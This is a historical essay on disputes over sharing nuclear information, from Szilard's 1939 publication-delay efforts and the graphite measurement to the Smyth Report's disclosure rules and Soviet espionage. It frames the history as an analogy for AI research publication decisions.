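# Nuclear disputes over sharing technical information with less trusted states, and what they imply for AI research

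## The atomic monopoly and the first attempts to withhold research

Nuclear secrecy is the practice of keeping technical information about atomic energy from people and states who might build weapons with it. Physicists began it privately in 1939, before any government took much interest, and governments took it over during the Second World War. Many of the disputes that followed were about whether Germany, then the Soviet Union, then friendly states such as Britain and Norway should have particular information, by which route and on what conditions. AI developers face a similar question when they decide whether to publish a result that less cautious competitors will also read. The comparison is common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI.

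### Fission, fissile material and ore

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that a neutron (an uncharged particle from the nucleus of an atom) can split the nucleus of uranium. This splitting, called fission, releases a large amount of energy. If it also releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, which can be kept steady in a reactor or made explosive in a bomb.

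Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, and only the small remainder is uranium-235, which fissions readily. A state can enrich uranium by separating out the uranium-235 in very large plants. Or it can build a reactor, in which some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into a new element, plutonium, which chemists then extract. An atomic bomb needs one of these two fissile materials, enriched uranium or plutonium. A reactor that runs on natural uranium also needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. The serious candidates in 1940 were heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that was plentiful but seldom pure enough.

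So physics was only part of the problem, and perhaps the easier part. In a Carnegie Council talk on his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, the historian Michael Gordin described how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Ore then became the bottleneck of the Soviet programme. Some of the project's scientists in Chicago had understood the importance of materials by 1944. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), they told policy makers that the ideas would not stay secret and that many nations could make bombs once they had fissile material.

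The atomic monopoly is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann split the uranium nucleus |
| March–April 1939 | French and American groups report that fission releases neutrons |
| September 1939 | War begins; French, German and British physicists stop publishing on fission |
| June 1940 | American journals adopt voluntary review of fission papers |
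| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team starts the first reactor, in Chicago |
| 1943 | The Soviet Union resumes bomb work that it had begun in 1940 |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1 August 1946 | The US Atomic Energy Act becomes law |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb, and the monopoly ends |

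Nobody in Washington knew how long the atomic monopoly would last. Groves settled on twenty years, partly because of his control over uranium ore, which was classified, so he could not tell most of his audience about it. Physicists, who knew and respected their Soviet colleagues, tended to estimate five years, and the Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir told Congress two and a half. The monopoly lasted four years. Gordin attributes much of the spread in estimates to a disagreement about what is hard in building a bomb. The physicists thought the science was more or less obvious and the engineering a detail, while Groves thought the engineering was nearly everything.

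That disagreement matters for judging how much a leak helps, because different kinds of information help a recipient in different ways. A fact, such as that fission releases neutrons or that a bomb is possible, can be stated in a sentence and helps by removing a doubt. According to Gordin, people in the American project were unsure until about 1943 whether a bomb could work at all. Hiroshima removed that doubt everywhere, so Soviet planners could commit money to a problem they knew was soluble. With a general plan, the recipient knows which plants to build and in what order, and avoids paying for the wrong ones. Know-how is practical skill that people learn by doing, such as producing graphite by the hundred tons without letting in traces of the wrong element. Written descriptions convey it poorly, so newcomers must learn it from people who have it or through their own failures.

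Uplift is the help that a piece of information gives towards a capability, and it is naturally measured in time. The measure that ultimately matters is the counterfactual time gained, which is how much sooner a recipient reaches the capability than it would have through its own work, theft or other people's publications.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, several years before anyone knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers in the dangerous area show their results only to colleagues in England,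 America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists found the proposal alien and suspected him of wanting money.

By early 1939 Szilard was at Columbia University in New York, and the discovery of fission had made his idea of a nuclear chain reaction plausible. He made the case for secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

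Only one other group, led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, was then doing the decisive experiment to find out whether fission releases neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that a chain reaction might lead to bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. No cable came, so in mid-March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

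The Columbia physicists had by then found the same thing, and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller pressed for a delay in publication. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French note arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission yields, was still unpublished. He also argued that if the Americans held firm, Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results too, since he would otherwise be sharing them without seeing theirs.

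On 31 March the Austrian émigré Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a scheme. Authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. It was an early attempt to choose who received nuclear research by how trustworthy their governments were. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to support the scheme. So did Niels Bohr, though he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that anyone could hide important results from military experts. Joliot replied within a week that he favored publishing immediately.

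Versions of Joliot's reasons recur in most later disputes. He wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it extended to every laboratory capable of taking up the question. Scientific journals and newspapers were already explaining what fission might do. Weart collected other motives that Joliot's collaborators later recalled. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The French expected rivals to publish first if they waited, and they needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than any bomb. They also thought the pact had little support beyond two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and would have been more impressed by a letter from Fermi or Bohr.

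Joliot also relied on a false report. An American news service had said that a Washington laboratory made the discovery before the French, and his first cable cited this as proof that the secret was already out.

In April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart traces official programmes to this estimate. George Thomson alerted the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks Szilard came very close to success. That seems generous, because the discovery of fission was already in physics libraries, the first French note was out, and any competent group that read it would have gone on to count the neutrons. The scheme might have delayed those letters by some months, but it could hardly have delayed them longer.

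### Censorship without a government

The war stopped physicists in Europe from publishing, which argument had failed to do. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, went on publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, and suggested paying young physicists something for the reputation they would give up by staying silent. At a meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer told the scientists that they could censor themselves if they liked, but the government would do nothing.

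By then some physicists had started to withhold their work. In February Szilard had held back his own long paper on reactor design, and he persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to hold back a thesis. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper in which he argued that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he had outlined one of the two routes to a bomb. At Szilard's request he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the paper. A few weeks later the same journal printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who reported the first step of Turner's process without having seen its connection with fission. Any scheme that relied on authors to identify their own dangerous results could fail in this way.

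Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin. Breit used his seat on a National Research Council committee to propose a plan to journal editors. They would send him papers on fission before printing them. His reviewers would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a small list of researchers, and the journals would eventually print the withheld papers under their original dates. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of August 1945, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts Breit's initiative around the beginning of June. The editors agreed within weeks of the June date, as France was falling. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

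Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed mainly because of his circumstances, not the strength of the argument. He held an official position and needed the consent of only a few editors in one country. By June 1940 his colleagues had also seen what a German victory looked like.

### The graphite figure

The best-known result that the physicists withheld was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi used about four tons of graphite to measure carbon's absorption cross section, the effective target area it presents to neutrons, and got 3.0 millibarns. The smaller the cross section, the better carbon works as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had allowed the 1939 papers to be published, had changed his mind, and the figure stayed secret.

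In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg with graphite from Siemens. Their value for pure carbon was 7.5 millibarns, plus or minus 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe advised against carbon, and the German programme turned to heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist makes much the same argument in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, and *Piles of piles* (2020) still attributes Germany's dependence on Norwegian heavy water to Bothe's error.

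Others doubt that there was much of an error. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who believed that Bothe measured correctly and that his graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) make the most thorough challenge in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They reexamined the German wartime reports, recalculated both sides' measurements, and found that both programmes had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which put all their absorption figures out by about a fifth. Fermi's 3.0 is close to the modern 3.15, but this was almost certainly luck, since the Americans got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German programme, had already predicted 3.0 in his report of December 1939.

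German physicists also found the impurity for themselves. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen reported that the Siemens graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. When the German Army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the boron but judged that nobody in Germany could practically make purer carbon. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, had stopped in January 1940, and steelmakers needed what coke there was. The Army wanted results it could use in the war, so it handed the work to a civilian ministry.

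The Americans also came close to giving up graphite. Their manufacturers said that they could not control boron either. The effort survived because the physicists took up an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company in the winter of 1941–42, and because the work then received the highest production priority of the war. National Carbon, the largest producer, reworked its process under the physicists' supervision, and even washed its workers' clothes in boron-free soap. No journal article would have conveyed this know-how and industrial capacity.

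Withholding the American value most likely set back Germany's understanding by a modest amount of time and its building of a reactor by little or none. Publication would have given German physicists a reason to suspect impurities some months before Hanle supplied one, but they would still have had the wrong coke. Park and colleagues make a strong case about the decision Germany made with what it knew. The Army's response is harder to predict if it had read in 1940 that Columbia thought carbon promising, since a rival's apparent success can bring more funding as well as correct errors. Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard, which Hatz summarises, similarly found that his secrecy efforts as a whole had limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably helped later censorship to develop.

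### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. They published the finding in the *Physical Review*. Two years later Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary note from Scientific Russia, he came across recent foreign journals, saw that articles on nuclear subjects had vanished from them, and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon. The Nuclear Museum says he wrote in 1942 to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the Soviet project. He urged Stalin to resume nuclear research and build a bomb. In 1943 the authorities recalled him from the front.

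The inference was not difficult for a reader who knew which names should have appeared in the tables of contents. Szilard had drawn a similar conclusion about Germany in April 1940, when he wrote to Joliot that the Germans were reportedly blocking publications on uranium and working in secrecy. The Americans had also done little to hide what they were doing. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

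The silence that Flerov noticed in the journals may have gained the Soviet Union only a little time. Soviet physicists had seen the military possibility before the journals went quiet. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued for it to the defence commissar in February 1941, largely from papers published abroad. And by the time Moscow acted on Flerov's advice, its spies had confirmed that the Western work existed. Still, the silence did help a country that hardly figured in the dispute of 1939, when Szilard and his friends were thinking mainly about Germany. Flerov could learn only from the missing articles that somebody thought uranium worth hiding. The Soviets still needed a plan, and their engineers still had to find the ore.

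## The Smyth Report of August 1945

The US government published much of such a plan itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released an account of the whole bomb project, which soon became known as the Smyth Report. Its author, Henry DeWolf Smyth, chaired the physics department at Princeton and had worked on the project since 1941. *Security Classification of Information*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), counts the report as the third declassification of atomic information. The first two were the bombings themselves, which revealed that an atomic bomb could work (Hiroshima) and that plutonium could serve as its fissile material (Nagasaki). The historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) writes in *The Smyth Report* that he knows of no other case in which a government released a concise history of a secret weapon within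 days of first using it.

### Two reasons to publish

Smyth recalled in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) that he discussed the idea in autumn 1943 with Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, and then with James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators. Conant and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime science, wanted the public to have some basic facts before it had to decide what to do about atomic energy. Smyth made their case in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), where he argued that citizens carry the final responsibility for policy and need information to exercise it wisely. Few of them could follow the physics, so he wrote for the engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to everyone else.

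General Groves wanted a published account to help protect the secrets that remained. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, and many would soon be going home. If the Army didn't tell them what they could discuss, each would have to guess, and Groves expected the secrets to leak out gradually. With the Smyth Report, they could talk about whatever it contained and would know to keep quiet about the rest. In his foreword, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, Groves told readers not to ask project staff for more and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authority faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

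Groves had learned some of this at Hanford, the project's plutonium production site in Washington State. According to Wellerstein, he first tried to keep the local press from printing anything, but reporters who got nothing went digging. He found that giving them a little information satisfied them. He also wanted Smyth to name more people. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* that Groves feared scientists and contractors who felt overlooked would give away secrets when they claimed credit after the war.

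OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Energy Department's history office, gives the same reasoning for the whole publicity programme that officials began in early 1944. They believed that releasing selected information would make the rest easier to protect. Looking back in 1962, Smyth found it interesting that those who wanted to tell the most and those who wanted to tell the least had both supported publishing a report, though they had not yet agreed on what it would contain.

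### Drafting and the rules for inclusion

Smyth wrote part-time at Princeton, in an office with barred windows and an armed guard next door around the clock. He originally planned to write everything down first and cut the secrets later, once somebody had decided what was secret. In February 1945 he sent a draft chapter on Los Alamos, the laboratory where the project designed and built the bombs, to its director, Robert Oppenheimer. By then he had already dropped nearly all the numerical constants. The censors had more trouble with this chapter than with most.

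In April Smyth wrote to Oppenheimer again and passed on what Groves and Conant wanted. Smyth could state in general terms the problem of turning fissile material into a weapon, but had to remove every approach to solving it. He could keep the nuclear physics but had to cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because the average scientist could hardly do any of that work without supplies and materials he could not get.

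Groves based that last reason on what outsiders could find out for themselves, rather than on whether they had the materials to use the information. A physicist could work out much of the theory of a chain reaction on a blackboard, so hiding it gained little. But he would need some plutonium to learn how the metal behaves, so that knowledge would stay secret as long as the project protected it. Smyth told Oppenheimer that he was not entirely clear how to apply the principle.

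The earliest written set of rules that Wellerstein found is in a letter from Groves to Smyth of 21 May 1945. FAS hosts a table that lists them beside later declassification criteria. A passage had to be worth printing, which meant that it met one of two conditions:

- It was important to a reasonable understanding of what the project as a whole had done.
- It was of true scientific interest and likely to help scientific workers in the United States.

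It also had to be safe to print, which meant that it met one of four more:

- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- Competent scientists could deduce or guess it from what they knew, together with the fact that the project had succeeded overall.
- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- A small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The rule set the size of the group at fifteen, of whom no more than five would be senior.

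Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, then went through the draft paragraph by paragraph with two other physicists to check that the rules justified everything in it. Groves also sent copies by courier to senior people across the project, some of whom had only a few hours to read the draft. The rules were still changing on 31 July, when "can be deduced" became "will surely be deduced". This made the test stricter, but the text was final by the same day, so the change can hardly have removed much.

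The small-group rule was an early attempt to measure uplift. It capped the work a released fact could save at what fifteen people could do in one year. For a state that could put thousands of people on a bomb, that saving would be small. But the rules applied to each passage separately, and none limited what a reader might gain from all the passages together. A test of this kind misses information such as which plants the Americans had built and which of them worked. That information also met the first condition for being worth printing better than anything else in the book.

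The rules did not mention recipients either. They took into account the benefit to American scientists and based the danger on how hard a fact was to discover. The later criteria in the FAS table do include how much a disclosure would help other nations, and some distinguish between helping countries with and without nuclear weapons.

### What stayed in and what came out

The published text has thirteen chapters, covering the physics of fission, the administrative history, the production of plutonium, and two ways of enriching uranium, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. Only one chapter is about the bomb, and it hardly goes past April 1943, when Los Alamos had barely begun work. Smyth left out implosion, although the Nagasaki bomb used it and it was the laboratory's main work from 1944. Nearly all the corrections that Oppenheimer eventually sent concerned material that the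 censors removed.

The account of gaseous diffusion shows how the rules worked within a chapter. The method separates uranium isotopes by passing a uranium gas through porous barriers. Smyth explains the principle and gives some elementary calculations, which Wellerstein thinks might look like a detailed account to an untrained eye. But Smyth does not say how the project made the barriers, which remains largely classified. He only hints at the corrosion that would have wrecked the plant, and gives no hint of how the engineers dealt with it. The chemistry of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel stayed secret until the 1960s.

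The Smyth Report reads as a story about physicists, although in August 1944 the two explicitly physics divisions at Los Alamos had about 20 per cent of its staff, compared with 22 per cent in chemistry and 28 per cent in engineering and ordnance. Rebecca Press Schwartz, who wrote her 2008 Princeton dissertation on the report, attributes its emphasis on physics partly to the security rules and partly to Smyth's own sense of what science was interesting. Chemists and metallurgists sent him angry letters for years.

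Groves thought the engineering was the hard part, so he could publish the physics without feeling that he had given much away. Physicists who disagreed could read the same text and conclude that it revealed the important part.

### Stimson's doubts and Truman's decision

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, considered the draft on 1 August 1945. It was about two hundred pages long, and he wrote in his diary, which Ptak (2008) reproduces, that he could not possibly read it, so he went over an outline with Groves and two aides. All of them would have preferred to publish nothing if they could have been sure of preventing "reckless statements by independent scientists", but Groves had concluded that a careful official statement was "the lesser evil". Stimson remained very doubtful, but the support of a man as conservative as Groves influenced him.

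The next day Groves and Conant spent two hours trying to convince Stimson that the text would not give vital secrets to the Soviet Union. They also needed British consent, because the project was an Allied one. Before he read the draft, James Chadwick, the physicist who led the project's British scientists, could not understand why the Americans would want to publish such a thing. Reading it alarmed him. After another meeting with Groves and Conant, he wrote a letter repeating Groves's argument that such a report might well be necessary to protect the essential facts. Wellerstein describes the British as giving way under pressure, so Chadwick may have changed his mind less than his letter suggests.

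President Truman made the final decision on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. Bush recalled that Truman listened to both sides, stared at the ceiling and said that he regretted having to make such decisions. Then he told them to release the report and ended the meeting. Truman wrote in his diary that he had ordered a release for Sunday "because so many fake scientists were telling crazy tales about it" (Truman Library transcript, 1945). He may have been thinking of a *New York Times* story from the day before, in which a scientist once connected to the project claimed that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years. The text that reporters received on 11 August included extra sentences on how little radioactivity the explosions had left on the ground.

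### Whether the plan was the secret

Leo Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy since before the war, objected to the report's release. Wellerstein notes that Szilard had formed his criticism by the time project scientists met in Chicago that summer to discuss what they could now say, and that he made it public in September, mainly to criticise Groves. A group of project scientists calling themselves the Atomic Scientists of Chicago gave a fuller version in the autumn, and Time's *International Heads Up* printed part of their statement. They thought the greatest secret had been that a bomb was possible at all. After that, they wrote, Smyth had given away "the most essential secret by describing along what road the development has to move". They thought trained people could follow any of the roads in the book and work out the details step by step, and they expected other countries to be able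 to make bombs in two to five years.

The Smyth Report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, explains at the start of its second plutonium chapter that the project had to investigate many alternative processes and every possible cause of failure, however unlikely. Smyth judged that a large percentage of the results from 1943 and 1944 would never serve their original purpose. A newcomer who knows which processes succeeded can skip much of that work. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who helped found the French nuclear programme, called the published details invaluable to any country starting out, because knowing in advance which approaches can succeed helps more than anything else in a wide field of research. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the report's publication "a serious breach of security" in 1947. In late 1952, president-elect Dwight Eisenhower complained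 that it had given away too much, including the exact locations of the plants.

Groves expected the general plan to come out whatever he did, because anyone could piece together from newspaper accounts which methods had worked and roughly how. He did not claim that the plan was worthless to a foreign reader, but he thought the details could stay secret, and he meant to protect them. His critics replied that anyone who started with the right methods would work out the details.

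A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania soon provided a rough test of the small-group rule. They had spent the war on radar and sonar and had no part in the bomb. According to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly from one member's son or daughter, they held seminars to work out the physics behind the Smyth Report and had turned their notes into a book by 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948. Nobody censored it, but somebody persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion, which Smyth had carefully omitted. This partly supports the critics, since a few competent outsiders had reached one of the most sensitive subjects in about a year. But they had done so only on paper, with no fissile material and no attempt to build anything, and Groves had never supposed that discussing a principle amounted to having a bomb.

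Szilard's side was probably right that the general plan was the most useful thing in the book, and Groves was probably right that it could not have stayed secret for long. If so, the harm done by publication depends on how long the plan would otherwise have taken to emerge and how much readers would have trusted it. Scattered newspaper stories would have been slower to collect and harder to believe than one account with a foreword by the general in charge. That suggests publication saved months for a country with no other source. The gain was smaller for the Soviet Union, whose spies had been sending reports for years.

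Smyth thought the effect impossible to estimate. Writing in 1962, he argued that Hiroshima had been the main disclosure, and that any large industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could then eventually make a bomb. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union developed the hydrogen bomb very quickly, although the United States never officially released information on it. He counted the public debates about civilian and international control as a benefit of the report, and could not imagine them taking place with less information. He was judging his own work, but he and Conant had wanted this benefit from the start, and Groves's critics seldom considered it.

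Elyse Graham called the book a "misinformation coup" in an article, and the physicist Frank von Hippel recently replied in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that the information in it was accurate. He says its purpose was to show journalists and former project staff where the secrecy lines ran, and that officials drew those lines around what they thought they could keep secret. Other countries found the book useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Wellerstein calls its emphasis on physics misleading as well as incomplete, because a reader who thinks he is learning how to make a bomb is learning almost everything except that. Von Hippel is right that this does not amount to misinformation, since Smyth said in his preface that security had affected both the detail and the general emphasis. But the book's accuracy does not answer Szilard's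 objection, because a false plan would not have helped anyone.

Groves's limit on disclosure did not fully settle the question for long. Truman ordered that nothing further be released, and Groves was content to wait because he expected Congress to pass a law that would relieve him of the problem. By the end of October he could see that Congress would not act soon. Scientists were asking for more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the Army to declassify their wartime work, so in November he had Tolman form a committee to draft a proper declassification policy. In 1962 Smyth still believed that events had proved the idea of an official limit correct.

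### Editions and the deleted sentence

The Army printed about a thousand copies from a typescript in August 1945. Groves was uneasy even about the title, "Atomic Bombs", and had a rubber stamp made so that staff could add it at the last moment. In the rush almost nobody did, so the book's long subtitle became its title. Smyth took no royalties, and anyone could reprint the text. The commercial publisher McGraw-Hill thought it was dull. Princeton University Press found paper for 60,000 copies and had the book in shops on 10 September. It was on the *New York Times* bestseller list from October until January and had sold nearly 127,000 copies by the time it went out of print in 1973.

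Soviet translators had a Russian text of the report typeset by mid-November 1945, and a publishing house that normally served the state railways issued it on 30 January 1946, in about 30,000 copies. Most went to scientists and engineers in the bomb project, but some reached other readers. Alexander Solzhenitsyn writes in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had a copy for two nights in a labour camp and later gave a talk on it, from memory, to a scientific society of prisoners in a Moscow jail.

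The Princeton edition omits a sentence about reactor poisoning that appeared in paragraph 8.15 of the Army's edition. As a reactor runs, fission produces new elements, some of which absorb neutrons and hinder the chain reaction. Smyth had written that an unforeseen effect of this kind very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Groves considered this a borderline secret while Smyth was drafting, but let it through. After the release he had second thoughts and removed the sentence.

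The Russian translators named the Princeton edition as their main source, but their book contains, word for word, the sentence that edition left out. The American physicist Arnold Kramish found it when he compared the texts in September 1948. He also saw other signs that the translators had used more than one edition and had noticed where the editions differed. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet technical man had studied the Smyth Report in great detail. He wrote that Soviet readers were very unlikely to have missed any of the references the Americans hoped they would overlook, and that the information about poisoning had "most certainly" been compromised.

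| Edition | Date | Copies | Sentence on poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army typescript edition | August 1945 | About 1,000 | Present |
| Princeton University Press | September 1945 | Nearly 127,000 by 1973 | Removed |
| His Majesty's Stationery Office, London | 1945 | – | Present |
| Russian translation | January 1946 | About 30,000 | Present |
| US Government Printing Office reprint | 1947 | – | Present |

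The translation does not prove what historians often say, that the censor drew attention to the sentence by cutting it. They may be right, since a reader who compared the two American editions would have found very few cuts, and this one would have stood out. But the translators could have started from the Army's edition, which had come out a month earlier, and kept the sentence when they checked their work against the Princeton text. The British edition and the American government's 1947 reprint also kept it, so a Soviet reader did not need to be especially alert to find it.

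A reactor builder could learn from the sentence to expect trouble from the products of fission, but not which product or how much trouble. In 1962 Smyth still listed the behaviour of xenon that had nearly stopped Hanford among the major secrets his report had not disclosed. He was right about the xenon, but the general warning had been in print since August 1945.

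## Spies and publications as sources for the Soviet bomb

Most of the Soviet scientists and engineers who worked from the Russian translation of the Smyth Report never knew that a few of their superiors also had about a thousand pages of documents from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Historians disagree about which source helped more. Gordin said in his Carnegie Council talk that the answer depends on both what the stolen documents contained and who in the Soviet project could use them.

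### What the agents, the book and the bombings supplied

The Nuclear Museum traces the first Soviet knowledge of the bomb projects to England. In July 1941 a committee of physicists told the British government in the MAUD report that a uranium bomb was possible and might take two or three years. By October a Soviet agent, John Cairncross, had passed the report to Moscow. The Soviets did not act on it at first because the German army was driving towards Moscow and nobody could spare much for a weapon that was years away, the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet police and intelligence services, also suspected a trap, because the material from the agents in Britain looked too good. Kurchatov did not see the report until about November 1942. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than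 Soviet physicists had thought.

Soviet physicists had already made some progress using a published paper. Rudolf Peierls, then in Birmingham, wondered whether he should publish his method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, but did so in 1940. He and Otto Frisch built on it when they persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously. In Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton used the same paper and also concluded that a bomb would need only a small amount of material. The German invasion stopped them from publishing their result.

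The most useful agents were at Los Alamos. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) compares the four whom historians have identified. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British nationality, was a senior theoretical physicist. He had earlier worked on the gaseous diffusion plant, so he understood both the bomb and the production of its material, as almost no other senior researcher did. Theodore Hall was the youngest physicist in the project. David Greenglass was a machinist, and Oscar Seborer, whom historians named only in 2019, was an electrical technician. Carr thinks that Greenglass and Seborer could each have supplied only a small part of the picture. He rejects a *New York Times* claim that Seborer played a crucial role, because no evidence shows what Seborer stole.

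Fuchs and Hall each reported what was probably the most valuable single fact, that the simpler of the two American bomb designs would not work with plutonium. Soviet physicists could not yet have found this out themselves, because they had no plutonium to measure. They now knew they would need implosion, which Smyth had left out of his report. It is less clear how much they learned about how to make it work. Gordin describes the agents' account as a basic idea, without formulas or dimensions, that the Soviets had to work out on their own. Holloway thinks Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and says the first Soviet bomb copied its design. Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen to copy it because they were under pressure to be quick.

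The Smyth Report supplied the general plan. According to Gordin, this included how many plants to build and what the factory workers needed to know. The Soviets also read American congressional testimony, interviews and newspaper articles, and could learn something from what the Americans left out.

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki affected Stalin more than anything his agents had sent. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov were still asking for only about 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory. Agents then reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around 10 July, but the Soviet project remained small. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that made it the state's highest priority.

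| What the project needed to know | Agents | Smyth Report and other open sources | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb is possible | Reported from 1941, but Beria had doubts | Confirmed afterwards | Proved |
| Which plants to build, and in what order | In part, from scattered papers | In outline | No |
| Plutonium can serve as the fissile material | Yes | Yes | Proved at Nagasaki |
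| Plutonium needs the harder bomb design | Yes, from Fuchs and Hall | No | No |
| How to run the plants reliably | Little | Little | No |
| Where to find uranium | No | No | No |

Official publication also helped end one agent's work for Moscow. Alan Nunn May, a physicist working on the bomb in Canada, had given a Soviet officer a small sample of enriched uranium, but he missed later meetings. In an explanation quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, he said he had decided that secret contacts were no longer appropriate, partly because the official release of information had begun and partly because he hoped for international control.

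### Secrecy inside the Soviet project

Beria and Kurchatov let only the heads of the largest laboratories and their deputies read the stolen documents, and each had to sign a promise not to pass the contents on. Kurchatov could not tell his staff where an idea came from. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that many of them supposed another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and that Kurchatov gained a great reputation for scientific intuition. Many physicists learned only in the late 1980s that the stories about espionage were true, and they were shocked because they had taken them for American propaganda.

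The papers arrived haphazardly, in English and often long out of date. Beria's fear of deception added to the work, because he had every item checked two or three times and set up parallel laboratories to do it. A separate group of German scientists worked on a bomb in case the Soviet teams failed. Beria did not trust his own scientists much either. When they started their experimental reactor in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure that it was running. Shortly after the 1949 test, he drove up to a physicist who had watched American tests in the Pacific and asked whether this one had looked the same.

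A stolen result saves a laboratory time even if the staff have to check it, because they know which experiment to do and roughly what to expect. But it saves less time than a result they can use without checking.

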